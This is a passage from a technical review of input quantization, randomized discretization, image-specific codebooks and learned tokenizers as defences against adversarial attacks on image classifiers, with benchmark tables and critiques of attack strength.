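Adversarial training gave better accuracy on both clean and attacked images. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than the two-level network's, but its proven accuracy was 18 points higher than the two-level network's accuracy under attack, a gap that no stronger attack can close. The architectures differ, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because the seven-layer network is less accurate with ordinary training (91.27% against 95.01%).

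The two-level network's 14.6-point drop in accuracy on clean images is also large by the standards of adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, trained for a budget of 8, with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on clean images.

Rounding still takes less computation than adversarial training because it needs no attacks during training. A developer without the computing power for adversarial training might accept rounding to eight levels, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and raised accuracy to 28% against an attacker limited to changes of 2 on the 0–255 scale. That is some protection, but Chen and colleagues do not report how the retrained network does at the usual limit of 8.

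### Too few levels or too many

Chen and colleagues explain the difference between digits and photographs with two requirements for a codebook. Its levels must be far enough apart that an attacker can't push a pixel from one to the next (separability), and the rounded image must keep enough information for a classifier to recognize it (representativity). A two-level codebook can meet both requirements for MNIST digits, because few of their pixels lie between black and white.

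They also prove that rounding works for an idealized dataset of this kind. Every pixel starts on one of a few true levels, and natural variation then moves it slightly. Suppose the true levels are at least 1 apart. The proof allows natural variation of up to 1/8. It also allows the quantizer's levels to miss the true ones by a small error ν, which must be below 1/16, and the attacker to change each pixel by up to 5ν, which is below 5/16. The total is always less than half the distance between levels:

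1/8 + 1/16 + 5/16 = 1/2

The attacked pixel therefore still rounds to the level that represents its true level. The network only has to tolerate levels that are off by a small amount, ν, to withstand an attack five times that size. The proof relies on gaps between the clusters of pixel values.

CIFAR-10 has no such gaps. Its training images contain about 4 million distinct colours, which showed no separate clusters when Chen and colleagues plotted samples of them. The colours were densest near the line from black through grey to white. The counting method therefore placed its levels along that line, where neighbouring colours are easy to confuse, and represented strong colours poorly.

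They illustrate the conflict between the two requirements with another one-pixel image. The scale from 0 to 1 is divided into equal stripes, and the class alternates from one stripe to the next. With ten stripes, each 0.1 wide, and images spread evenly across them, a two-level quantizer merges five stripes into each level. Three of the five belong to one class and two to the other, so no classifier can exceed 60% accuracy. With ten levels, one in the middle of each stripe, a classifier can label every image correctly. But an attacker who can shift the pixel by up to 0.05 can then push 90% of the images across a threshold, which changes the classifier's answer for each of them.

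The striped example is limited evidence about photographs because its true class changes every 0.1, so a classifier without a quantizer would be just as easy to fool. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when its pixels change by 8 out of 255, and over such short distances it is mainly the network's answer that changes.

Chen and colleagues' main argument is that an ordinary network misclassifies many images very close to a clean one. A quantizer has to preserve fine differences to keep the network accurate, so an attacker can still reach many different rounded images, and the network is likely to misclassify at least one of them. This is plausible but not proven, because the attacker can reach only rounded images, and the network's mistakes could lie elsewhere. Retraining on rounded images changes the network's answers on the kind of image an attacker can reach, which may be why it helped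 on CIFAR-10.

The account also fits the small effect of fine rounding on adversarially trained networks. These networks already make fewer mistakes on images close to a clean one, so blocking some of the attacker's changes helps little.

### A certificate from the levels within reach

For any given image, Chen and colleagues can replace this general argument with a check. Take a pixel x whose nearest level c is a distance d away, and another level c′ a distance d′ away. After a change of at most ε, the pixel is at most d + ε from c and at least d′ − ε from c′. The quantizer can switch to c′ only if c′ is then at least as close as c, which requires

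d′ ≤ d + 2ε

With levels at 0 and 1 and a budget of ε = 0.1, a pixel at 0.35 has d = 0.35 and d′ = 0.65. Since d′ is more than d + 2ε = 0.55, the pixel always rounds to 0. A pixel at 0.42 has d = 0.42 and d′ = 0.58, which is less than d + 2ε = 0.62, so an attacker can make it round to 1. With two levels, the condition holds exactly when the pixel lies within ε of the threshold, so the number of changeable pixels is the threshold exposure described earlier.

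The program then lists every rounded image that an attacker could produce and runs the network on each. If the network classifies them all correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed. With two levels, an image with n changeable pixels has 2^n possible rounded versions, which quickly becomes too many to check. Chen and colleagues set a limit of 2^25 to 2^30 versions, depending on the budget, and counted any image that exceeded it as not certified. The table gives their results for 10,000 MNIST test images.

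| Budget (0–1 scale) | Proven correct | Some outcome wrong | Too many outcomes to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a budget of 0.1, the check narrows robust accuracy on these images to between 96.43% and 97.73%. It reaches 97.73% only if every unchecked image is robust. The lower bound was also a strong result at the time, since the best earlier certified accuracy that Chen and colleagues cite for this budget is 94.18%, from a much more complicated method.

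At 0.3, the certificate covers only 4.31% of images, while the best accuracy under attack was 97.32%, and the true figure could be anywhere in between. The program left nearly all of the remaining images unchecked. Its good results on the images it did check are weak evidence about the rest, because the checked images have the fewest changeable pixels and are probably the easiest to defend.

Chen and colleagues also measured how many outcomes a typical image has. For the median MNIST image, 47 of the 784 pixels can change level, which gives 2^47 outcomes, or about 140 trillion. They report "approximately 47" outcomes, but that is the number of pixels. They do not state the budget for this measurement, but 0.3 fits best, because at 0.15 most images had fewer than 2^26 outcomes.

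For CIFAR-10 with a codebook of 300 colours, an attacker can turn the median image into about 300^276 different rounded images, equivalent to between four and five reachable colours for each of its 1,024 pixels. Chen and colleagues use this to explain a gap they saw after adversarially retraining a CIFAR-10 network on images with 50 colours. The network's accuracy under attack was nearly 100% on its training images but no more than 50% on test images. Training can teach the network the right answer for rounded images that an attacker can reach from the training set, but an attacker who starts from a test image reaches different ones.

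The number of changeable values depends on the codebook and the budget as well as on the type of image. By the estimate above, a two-level CIFAR-10 image has about 48 changeable values at a budget of 2, almost as many as the median digit has at a budget 38 times as large. Rounding helped in both cases.

### Thresholds that a network learns by itself

The high scores on digits need some caution too, because adversarial training on MNIST already produces something like a quantizer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) inspected the first layer of its adversarially trained MNIST networks. The layer has 32 filters, each of which can combine neighbouring pixels in its own way, but the trained networks used only three. Each of those three had a single non-zero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time and computed

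max(0, αx − β)

where α and β are constants that the network learned.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. A pixel at 0.05 gives an output of 0, and it still does after an attacker raises it by 0.3. The filter erases the perturbation, as rounding to black would. Above the threshold, unlike a quantizer's output, the filter's output keeps rising with the pixel's value. Lowering a white pixel from 1 to 0.7 lowers the output from 0.6 to 0.3.

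With three such filters, the rest of the network receives three copies of the image, each with its own threshold. Adding a quantizer in front of a network like this should therefore make little difference. Two studies found this when they included the quantizer in adversarial training. Chen and colleagues' retrained two-level network scored 92.89% at a budget of 0.3, compared with 92.72% for the original. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports 91.14% with a black-and-white quantizer and 89.72% without one.

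The 97.32% in the first table is well above both of these results, and it came from a network that was not trained on rounded images. This could be because the attack found no useful gradients. Chen and colleagues took the network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. If its filters are like the ones that paper describes, a pixel that the quantizer has rounded to 0 lies below all three thresholds, where the filters' output is flat. Because this flat region is inside the network, the gradient for that pixel is zero even with a stand-in for the quantizer, so it gives the attack no information about which dark pixels to brighten.

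Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but other work makes it more plausible. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also found thresholding filters in MNIST networks, and reports that they often coincide with vulnerability to gradient-free attacks. But some networks with more of these filters resisted such attacks better than networks with fewer, so the number of filters alone is not a reliable sign of gradient masking.

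Judging by the other scores for adversarially trained networks, rounding seems to add between 0.2 and 1.4 points on MNIST. Without adversarial training, rounding raises a network's score from 0% to 75%, or to 81% with retraining. Rounding therefore seems to be a partial, low-compute substitute for adversarial training on digits, and it helps much less when a network already has that training.

### Digits under other kinds of change

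Chen and colleagues' tests all limit the change to each pixel separately, which suits a quantizer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, only the grey pixels can change level, and in MNIST most of these lie along the edges of strokes. So the attacker can make strokes thicker or thinner, but rounding would remove any new stroke.

An ℓ2 budget doesn't have this restriction. Pushing a black pixel up to the threshold takes a change of 0.5, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 2 can turn any 16 black pixels white, because 16 × 0.5² = 2². Changing all 47 pixels of the median digit by 0.3 has about the same ℓ2 length, but the ℓ2 attacker can place the new white pixels anywhere. This helps explain why the annealing search, which had an ℓ2 budget, still fooled the weightless network on most digits even when its inputs were black and white.

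Rounding is even less useful when the limit is on the number of pixels an attacker can change (ℓ0). The attacker can then turn a black pixel fully white, and the quantizer leaves it white. If the attacker sets the pixel to a grey just above the threshold, the quantizer rounds it up to white.

Calling a digit classifier robust without naming a norm therefore requires results under all three norms. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) tested its classifier, ABS, under all three, using attacks that follow gradients, attacks that need only the model's scores or final answers, and an attack designed around the structure of ABS. The paper concluded that MNIST was "far from being solved in terms of adversarial robustness". In the tests on relabelled digits described earlier, the two-level version of ABS was stable partly because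 it ignored changes that people could see.

The digit result should carry over best to data that are already nearly binary, such as scanned print, line drawings or forms with ticked boxes, as long as the attacker has to make small changes to many values.

### Current benchmarks

None of the leading results on these two datasets appears to come from quantized inputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. In April 2026, it listed 98 robust models, and no title or note mentioned input quantization. The best model, an adversarially trained network that used 300 million extra synthetic images, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack. The 2017 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* scores 44.04% under attack.

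Quantization's absence from the leaderboard is weak evidence against it by itself, because few researchers may have thought it worthwhile to train a large network on rounded images after the re-tests of 2018. Chen and colleagues found small gains for adversarially trained networks, so a current model might gain a point or two from rounding to 16 or 32 levels.

Results for MeanSparse, the method near the top of the leaderboard that is closest to input quantization, suggest that such a gain might not last. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to suppress small variations of its internal values around their mean. This resembles a quantizer with one wide flat cell in the middle, but it acts inside the network instead of on the input. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to improve three leading models. Attacks that used a smooth approximation of the modification then reduced all three scores to below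 those of the original networks, according to RobustBench's separate lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Original network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, attack with a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | **73.71%** | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | **71.07%** | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | **42.66%** | 44.78% | 42.25% |

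Bunzel still cited the higher figure in July 2026, naming the first MeanSparse model in the table as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28%.

Mao and colleagues report certified accuracy on MNIST of 98.52% at a budget of 0.1 and 93.95% at 0.3, compared with 96.43% and 4.31% for Chen and colleagues' certificate. Both of the higher figures come from TAPS, a method that relies partly on interval bound propagation. This technique calculates the range of values that each layer can produce, instead of listing possible inputs. Mao and colleagues give the example of a tiny network that computes 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2, so the maximum lies between 0 and 2, and so does the output. This proves that the output is never negative for any inputs in that range.

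The ranges grow looser from layer to layer, so this method works well only for networks trained to keep them tight. Mao and colleagues' more precise verification program could not certify any of the first ten digits for an adversarially trained network, even with 1,000 seconds per digit. At a budget of 0.1, rounding made a proof possible for a network without that special training.

Interval bounds could help with rounded digits. At 0.3, a typical digit has 47 pixels that can be either black or white and 737 that cannot change. The fixed pixels would add no uncertainty to the calculation, and the program wouldn't have to list 2^47 outcomes. Chen and colleagues did not try this, and the methods in *CTBENCH* do not round their inputs, so neither shows how much of the gap at 0.3 could be closed by combining rounding with interval bounds.

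The figures from *CTBENCH* may no longer be the highest. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned the same family of methods for many balances between clean and certified accuracy, and often improved on published results. They found that recent methods had advanced less than their developers claimed, especially at larger budgets. The methods in the paper differ in how they compute and weight the bounds during training, and none quantizes the input.

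## Do randomized, image-specific or learned codebooks do better?

Chen and colleagues' quantizers use the same levels for every image and always round a given pixel value the same way, so an attacker can work out exactly which pixels to change and by how much. Researchers have tried to remove this advantage by adding noise before rounding, fitting the levels to each image, and training a network to produce the codes.

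### Adding noise before rounding

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) proposed a quantizer with two random steps. It samples 100 pixels from the image, adds Gaussian noise to them and picks a few whose values are far apart as its levels. It then adds fresh noise to every pixel and replaces each with the nearest level. An ordinary classifier processes the result without retraining.

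The noise makes a threshold less abrupt. Suppose the levels are 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the MNIST experiments. A pixel at 0.45 then comes out white 37% of the time. If an attacker raises it to 0.55, that increases to 63%. Without noise, the same change would always turn the pixel from black to white.

Zhang and Liang's guarantee uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

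D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

The sum runs over all possible outcomes v. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as their samples become easier to tell apart. Here, P describes the random versions of the clean image, and Q those of the attacked image. If an attacker changes one value by ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the divergence for that value is ε²/(2σ²). The noise on each value is independent, so the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for all the values.

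By the data processing inequality, applying the same processing step to both distributions cannot increase the divergence between them. This covers both rounding to fixed levels and running the classifier. The guarantee therefore comes from the noise, and rounding may tighten it but cannot weaken it. Without noise, each image has a single rounded version, so the divergence is zero if the two images' rounded versions match and infinite if even one pixel differs.

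How much rounding tightens the bound depends on the pixel's value. The table shows the formula's results for a change of 0.1, using the MNIST noise level and fixed quantization levels of 0 and 1.

| Pixel, clean → attacked | Chance of white, clean → attacked | Divergence with noise only | Divergence after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.1 | 0.04% → 0.4% | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| 0.45 → 0.55 | 37% → 63% | 0.22 | 0.14 |

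Rounding removes almost all the divergence for a black pixel but only about a third for a pixel near the threshold. Like rounding alone, the method works best when few pixels lie between levels.

### From divergence to a certificate

The bound on divergence leads to a bound on the classifier's answers. Because the processing is random, the same image can get different answers on different runs. Zhang and Liang define the margin as the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. An attack with divergence D can reduce the margin by at most √(2D), so the correct class stays the most likely one if

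D < ½ × margin²

The paper's final condition reverses this inequality, but the text before it is correct. If the classifier gives the right answer 90% of the time and its most common wrong answer 5% of the time, the margin is 0.85 and D must stay below 0.36. Even at the maximum margin of 1, D must stay below 0.5. When D is below the limit, running the system many times and taking the most frequent answer gives the correct class with high probability.

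A limit of 0.5 is very strict for a whole image. With noise alone, an MNIST digit has a divergence of about 174 (784 pixels × 0.22) at a budget of 0.1. Rounding would reduce this only to about 1.9, even if every pixel were black. Zhang and Liang therefore also tested a version that shrinks the digit before rounding, to 7 by 7 pixels at this budget. At every budget, its certified accuracy was higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack, which fell to 12.0% at a budget of 0.1.

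Choosing the levels from the attacked image adds a term to the bound, because the attacker can influence the sampled pixels. With 100 samples and the MNIST noise level, this term alone is 22 at a budget of 0.1. The MNIST certificates therefore presumably use levels fixed in advance, which the method allows and which eliminate the term.

Randomized discretization without shrinking scored 94.4% under a 40-step PGD attack at the same budget. That is below the 96.43% that Chen and colleagues *proved* for two-level rounding without noise, although the networks may have been trained differently. Zhang and Liang also found that their method made an adversarially trained MNIST network less robust.

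For ImageNet photographs, the certificates are useful only below a budget of 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, a tenth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. Rounding cut the bound on the divergence to about a third of its noise-only value. Since the divergence grows with the square of the budget, rounding increases the certifiable budget by a factor of only about √3.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

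Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the levels are fixed in advance, randomized discretization with voting is a special case of randomized smoothing in which the classifier first rounds each noisy copy to those levels.

Smoothing's standard guarantee comes from the flat-boundary argument used earlier to compare noise with attacks. If the right class gets 90% of the noisy votes, the worst possible classifier has a flat boundary 1.28σ away, so no perturbation with a smaller ℓ2 norm can change the majority. For two classes, the KL argument with noise alone guarantees only 0.8σ. The gap widens as the classifier becomes more consistent, because the KL argument can never guarantee more than σ, while smoothing guarantees 3.09σ with 99.9% of the votes.

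Randomized smoothing's guarantee has to hold for any classifier, including one that is sensitive to tiny changes in black pixels. With σ = 0.15, the guarantee covers changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.46 when one class gets 99.9% of the votes, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on MNIST allows an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8. Zhang and Liang can certify larger ℓ∞ budgets for digits because they use the fact that rounding removes most changes to black pixels. Noise alone gave very low certified accuracy in their tests.

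### What noise and rounding each add on photographs

Zhang and Liang tested their method on 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 competition, using five levels per image and noise with a standard deviation of 32 on the 0–255 scale. They attacked each defence with ten steps of PGD. For the random defences, they averaged 100 gradients at each step because a single random gradient would be unreliable. They also attacked RandMix, a smooth version of their method that replaces each noisy pixel with a weighted average of the levels instead of the nearest level.

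| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Four levels per channel, no noise | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise, no rounding | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then rounding | 56.0% | 46.0% | **29.4%** |
| Noise, then smooth version (RandMix) | **60.7%** | **48.3%** | 28.3% |

Rounding alone added at most 4.4 points, while noise alone added 41 at the smallest budget. Rounding after the noise made no real difference at a budget of 1 but added 16 to 18 points at the larger budgets. When Zhang and Liang varied the amount of noise at a budget of 1, the best RandMix result was 7.4 points above the best result with noise alone. Without noise, RandMix had very low accuracy.

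Choosing levels from each image helped too. When RandMix used eight fixed colours instead, its accuracy at a budget of 2 fell from 48.8% to 33.6%, only a few points above the accuracy with noise alone.

These figures are upper estimates of robust accuracy, because the attack ran for only ten steps and Zhang and Liang tested the real quantizer on images from an attack on RandMix. A similar shortcut had made attacks on thermometer encoding much less effective. The shortcut probably doesn't explain the real quantizer's score, since RandMix scored about the same under direct attack. RandMix's outputs aren't limited to a few levels, so its score also suggests that the benefit comes from pulling pixels towards common colours and doesn't require strict rounding.

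Randomized discretization did especially well against the competition's three best attacks, keeping at least 69.0% accuracy against each at a budget of 8. The competition's three best defences each fell to between 27.7% and 33.8% against at least one of these attacks. But the competitors had not designed their attacks for randomized discretization, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker who knows the defence. Plain rounding to four levels also kept at least 61.2% accuracy against each attack, although it had fallen to 3.4% under the white-box attack at half the budget.

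### A codebook for each image

Feng, Feng and Prakash (2020), in *Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness*, argue that Chen and colleagues' method fails on photographs because it uses one codebook for the whole dataset. For example, a picture of a stop sign is mostly red and white, which are far apart, while a picture of a flamingo needs pink, which is close to red. A shared codebook must include both pink and red, though possibly neither picture needs both.

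They prove that image-specific codebooks can do better on a dataset they build from MNIST. They turn every digit black and white, then recolour it with every possible pair of greys at least w apart on the 0–255 scale. Their quantizer sets its threshold halfway between the darkest and lightest pixels in the attacked image.

For example, suppose a digit is drawn in greys of 100 and 140, and an attacker has a budget of 9, so each pixel can change by at most 9. The darker pixels end up between 91 and 109, and the lighter ones between 131 and 149. The attacker can only move the threshold between 111 and 129, so it still separates the two groups. The system then recolours them black and white, which recovers the original digit exactly. This works for any budget below w/4, and robust accuracy then equals clean accuracy.

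With any fixed codebook, some images in this dataset have a colour right at a threshold. An attacker can split an area of that colour into two colours by changing pixel values by just 1. Feng and colleagues conclude that a fixed codebook offers no guarantee here without further assumptions, but they don't prove that its accuracy must fall.

The proof also shows that an attacker halves the safe budget by influencing the codebook. If the threshold stayed halfway between the two clean greys, the half-step guarantee would hold for any budget below w/2. Because the attacker can move the threshold as well as the pixels, it holds only for budgets below w/4.

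This dataset also doesn't strictly require an image-specific codebook. Stretching each image's contrast until its darkest pixel is 0 and its lightest is 255, then rounding at a fixed threshold halfway between them, gives the same black-and-white digit. Real photographs have more than two colours, so the proof is mainly an argument that adapting to an image can help.

### Blurring, then fitting the colours

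Feng and colleagues developed Essential Features, a defence for photographs. It first blurs the image, more in smooth areas and less near strong edges, to bring the colours of isolated altered pixels closer to those of their neighbours. It then uses k-means clustering to find the main colours in a small copy of the image. It builds a palette from these colours, skipping any whose distance from one already chosen is within three times the attack budget, and replaces each pixel with the nearest colour in the palette.

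They tested it with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, RESISC45 (aerial photographs in 45 classes) and Imagenette (ten easy classes from ImageNet). The ℓ∞ budget, on the 0–255 scale, was 8 for CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 and 4 for Imagenette. They set each ℓ2 budget to the length of a perturbation that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget.

Their PGD attack ran the real defence in the forward pass and treated the rounding as the identity function in the backward pass. It calculated exact gradients through the blur, assuming that the amount of blur at each pixel stayed fixed. The table gives accuracy under this attack, except for the fixed codebook, which was tested with the attack Chen and colleagues had designed for it. All the networks were adversarially trained, but the one with the fixed codebook was not trained on rounded images.

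| Treatment | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | RESISC45, ℓ∞ | RESISC45, ℓ2 | Imagenette, ℓ∞ | Imagenette, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.72% | 20.15% | 43.89% | 12.09% | 75.97% | 65.50% |
| Fixed codebook | **52.91%** | 26.42% | 46.27% | 16.36% | 78.70% | 70.83% |
| Blur only | 50.05% | 23.15% | 41.38% | 21.47% | 76.2% | 66.50% |
| Image-specific codebook only | 50.14% | 29.45% | 45.24% | 30.80% | 79.90% | 71.62% |
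| Blur and image-specific codebook | 51.97% | **38.46%** | **53.33%** | **52.44%** | **80.71%** | **72.28%** |

On Imagenette, most of the improvement came from the codebook. On RESISC45, neither step helped much by itself under the ℓ∞ attack, but together they added more than nine points. Under the ℓ2 attack they added 40 points, about twice the gain from the codebook alone. Clean accuracy on RESISC45 also rose, from 82.00% to 88.24%. On CIFAR-10, the full defence made almost no difference under the ℓ∞ attack.

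Feng and colleagues suggest that blurring brings an altered pixel close enough to its original colour for rounding to restore it. That is plausible, but the combination may also be harder to attack with gradients, which would make it look more robust than it is.

Essential Features did not replace adversarial training. With ordinary training, the full version scored 2.46% on CIFAR-10 and 3.42% on RESISC45 under the ℓ∞ attack. It also didn't help on the German traffic signs, where an adversarially trained network scored 78.24% without rounding, 81.16% with a fixed codebook and 73.25% with Essential Features.

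### Signs that the attack was too weak

Feng and colleagues also ran Square Attack for 1,000 iterations on 500 images from each dataset. This attack needs no gradients because it makes random changes to an image and keeps those that increase the model's error. The RESISC45 results raise doubts about the largest gains.

| RESISC45 network | PGD, ℓ∞ | Square Attack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Square Attack, ℓ2 |
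|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preprocessing | 43.89% | 63.8% | 12.09% | 46.8% |
| Blur only | 41.38% | 64.2% | 21.47% | 52.0% |
| Image-specific codebook only | 45.24% | 60.4% | 30.80% | 63.0% |
| Both | 53.33% | 50.6% | 52.44% | 60.8% |

On the network without preprocessing, PGD was much stronger than Square Attack, as expected given its full access to the network. With both steps, PGD was weaker by less than three points, which Feng and colleagues note could be chance with 500 images. However, PGD lost its 20-point advantage only when the network had both steps, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may come from gradients that are less useful to the attack. Under the ℓ∞ version of Square Attack, the full defence scored 13 points lower than the network without preprocessing.

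The ℓ2 results are harder to trust. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, so a network can't be more robust at the ℓ2 budget. Yet Square Attack left the full defence with 60.8% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget and 50.6% at the ℓ∞ budget. If both tests used the same images, the 60.8% must be at least ten points too high.

Accuracy under PGD was almost the same for both budgets. Feng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the extra room in the ℓ2 budget allows hardly any new attacks. But that budget is large enough to change a solid patch of 16 by 16 pixels by half the brightness scale in every channel, and neither the blur nor the rounding would remove such a patch. PGD may have failed to use the extra room, which is a common warning sign of gradient masking.

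### Attacking the codebook itself

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can influence an image's codebook, and they use blurring partly to limit this. They also tried attacks that add edges, attacks that favour a small set of colours, and the smooth stand-in from Chen and colleagues, but none did better than their main attack. They report no attack that deliberately shifts the codebook.

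Such an attack could exploit the minimum distance between colours. At a budget of 8, the palette excludes any colour within 24 of one it already contains. Suppose two of the main colours in a photograph are 26 apart. An attacker who moves all the pixels of one colour 3 closer to the other reduces the distance to 23, so the palette drops one of them. Every pixel of the dropped colour then takes the other colour, even though it was far from any threshold in the clean image.

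PGD with the identity function would find this only by luck. The attack recalculates the palette at every step, but it computes the gradient as if each output pixel depended only on the matching input pixel. Square Attack tests the real palette, but its random changes are unlikely to move a whole colour in one direction. Zhang and Liang dealt with the problem more directly by making their sampling step differentiable, so their attack could account for the choice of levels.

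### Tokens from a trained encoder

The third approach rounds vectors that represent patches of the image, rather than pixel values. A vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, cuts a picture into patches and converts each patch into a vector. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2021; a different Mao from the co-author of *CTBENCH*) adds a second representation of each patch. A separate network, the encoder, turns the patch into another vector and replaces it with the nearest of 1,024 entries in a learned codebook. The entry's number is called the patch's token.

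If E is the encoder, the token for patch x is

z = the j that minimizes ‖E(x) − vⱼ‖

where v₁ to v₁₀₂₄ are the codebook's entries. The encoder learns to produce vectors from which a second network can rebuild the image. Similar patches can therefore share a token even if their pixels differ a lot.

Mao and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet and tested their robustness to distribution shift, a change in the kind of images a model receives. They used seven datasets whose images differ from ordinary photographs or are unusually difficult. The table shows the results for their standard-sized transformer. The last row is an error score, so lower is better.

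| Test images | Pixels only | Tokens only | Tokens and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 78.73% | 78.67% | **79.48%** |
| Art and cartoons | 38.15% | **48.82%** | 44.77% |
| Sketches | 28.60% | **39.10%** | 34.59% |
| Photographs in the style of paintings | 10.39% | **22.19%** | 19.38% |
| Objects in unusual settings | 28.71% | 30.27% | **30.55%** |
| New photographs like those in ImageNet | 67.34% | 66.52% | **68.05%** |
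| Naturally difficult photographs | 16.92% | 14.77% | **17.20%** |
| ImageNet-C (error score) | 53.51 | 55.21 | **46.22** |

Tokens helped most when an object's texture changed but its shape did not. On images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, the prediction of the transformer with tokens and pixels matched the shape in 62% of the cases where it matched either one, compared with 42% for the transformer with only pixels. The transformer with only tokens did slightly worse than the one with only pixels on ImageNet-C, the noise and blur benchmark, so discarding detail did not make the model robust to corruption in general.

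As a control, Mao and colleagues replaced the tokens with continuous features from a network with the same architecture as their encoder. The gains disappeared, which suggests that the rounding matters and not just the extra network. However, the features described the whole image, while each token describes one patch, so the control may have changed more than the rounding. In a test with a smaller encoder, a codebook with 4,096 entries gave better results than a coarser one with 1,024 on most of the datasets.

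The paper says that tokens don't change under small perturbations, but it reports no gradient-based attack. The "naturally difficult photographs" come from ImageNet-A, a dataset introduced as a collection of natural adversarial examples. These are unaltered pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, so they don't test resistance to an attacker.

### Small changes to pixels, large changes to vectors

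Other discrete image tokenizers have turned out to be easy to attack. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, changed pixels to move the encoder's vectors as far as possible from their original positions:

maximize Σ ‖E(x + δ)ᵢ − E(x)ᵢ‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The sum covers every vector that describes the image. The attack needs the encoder, but not the codebook, the correct label or the model that will use the tokens.

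At a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale, the attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier built on UniTok, a recent tokenizer, from 67.3% to 0.0%. AutoAttack, with a stand-in for the rounding, had the same effect. The average score of FuseLIP, which uses a different tokenizer, fell from 77.3% to 4.0% on four classification and image-search tasks.

An ordinary input quantizer acts on pixel values, but a learned codebook quantizes an encoder's output. A perturbation can therefore grow in the encoder before it reaches the quantizer, as it can with rounded activations. Unless something limits that growth, the half-step guarantee does not protect against pixel perturbations.

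A token can also change without much harm. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that at a budget of 4, even attacks that failed to fool FuseLIP changed about 125 of an image's 128 tokens. Neighbouring codebook entries can have similar meanings, so the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of damage.

Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, tested this with two attacks on chest X-rays and photographs of retinas and skin. One pushes each vector across the nearest boundary and stops rewarding further movement once the token changes, while the other keeps pushing. On MedITok, a tokenizer for medical images, each attack changed about 99% of the tokens.

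The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. For a classifier that takes MedITok's tokens as input, the AUC fell from 0.919 to 0.868 under the first attack and to 0.239 under the second. The budget was only 1 on the 0–255 scale (2/255 on the paper's scale, which runs from −1 to 1).

The same difference appeared in LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images and uses MedITok as its encoder. At a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale, the attack that keeps pushing left 1% of its answers correct, while the one that stops left 98% correct. Under the stronger attack, the model reported advanced eye disease in a healthy retina and called a malignant skin lesion benign. Random noise with the same budget changed 75% of the tokens but did no harm, so surviving noise again did not predict surviving an attack. The experiment used only 99 cases.

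The damage also depends on how a system uses the tokens. Some systems turn them back into an image and classify that. When Loughzali and colleagues attacked such systems using the correct labels, AUC fell to 0.013 or less with all four tokenizers they tested. The same altered images left AUC between 0.74 and 0.78 for classifiers that read the tokens directly. One of the four tokenizers, FSQ, has no learned codebook and rounds each number in the encoder's output to a fixed level. It failed like the others, so this familiar kind of rounding doesn't protect an image if an encoder comes first.

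### Training the encoder

The most effective defence in these studies changes the encoder and leaves the codebook unchanged. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained encoders without labels to give nearly the same vectors for clean and attacked images. The table shows UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack.

| Budget used in training | Clean | Attack budget 2 | Attack budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
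| None | **67.3%** | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 58.3% | **40.3%** | 23.6% |
| 12 | 50.4% | 36.5% | **25.6%** |

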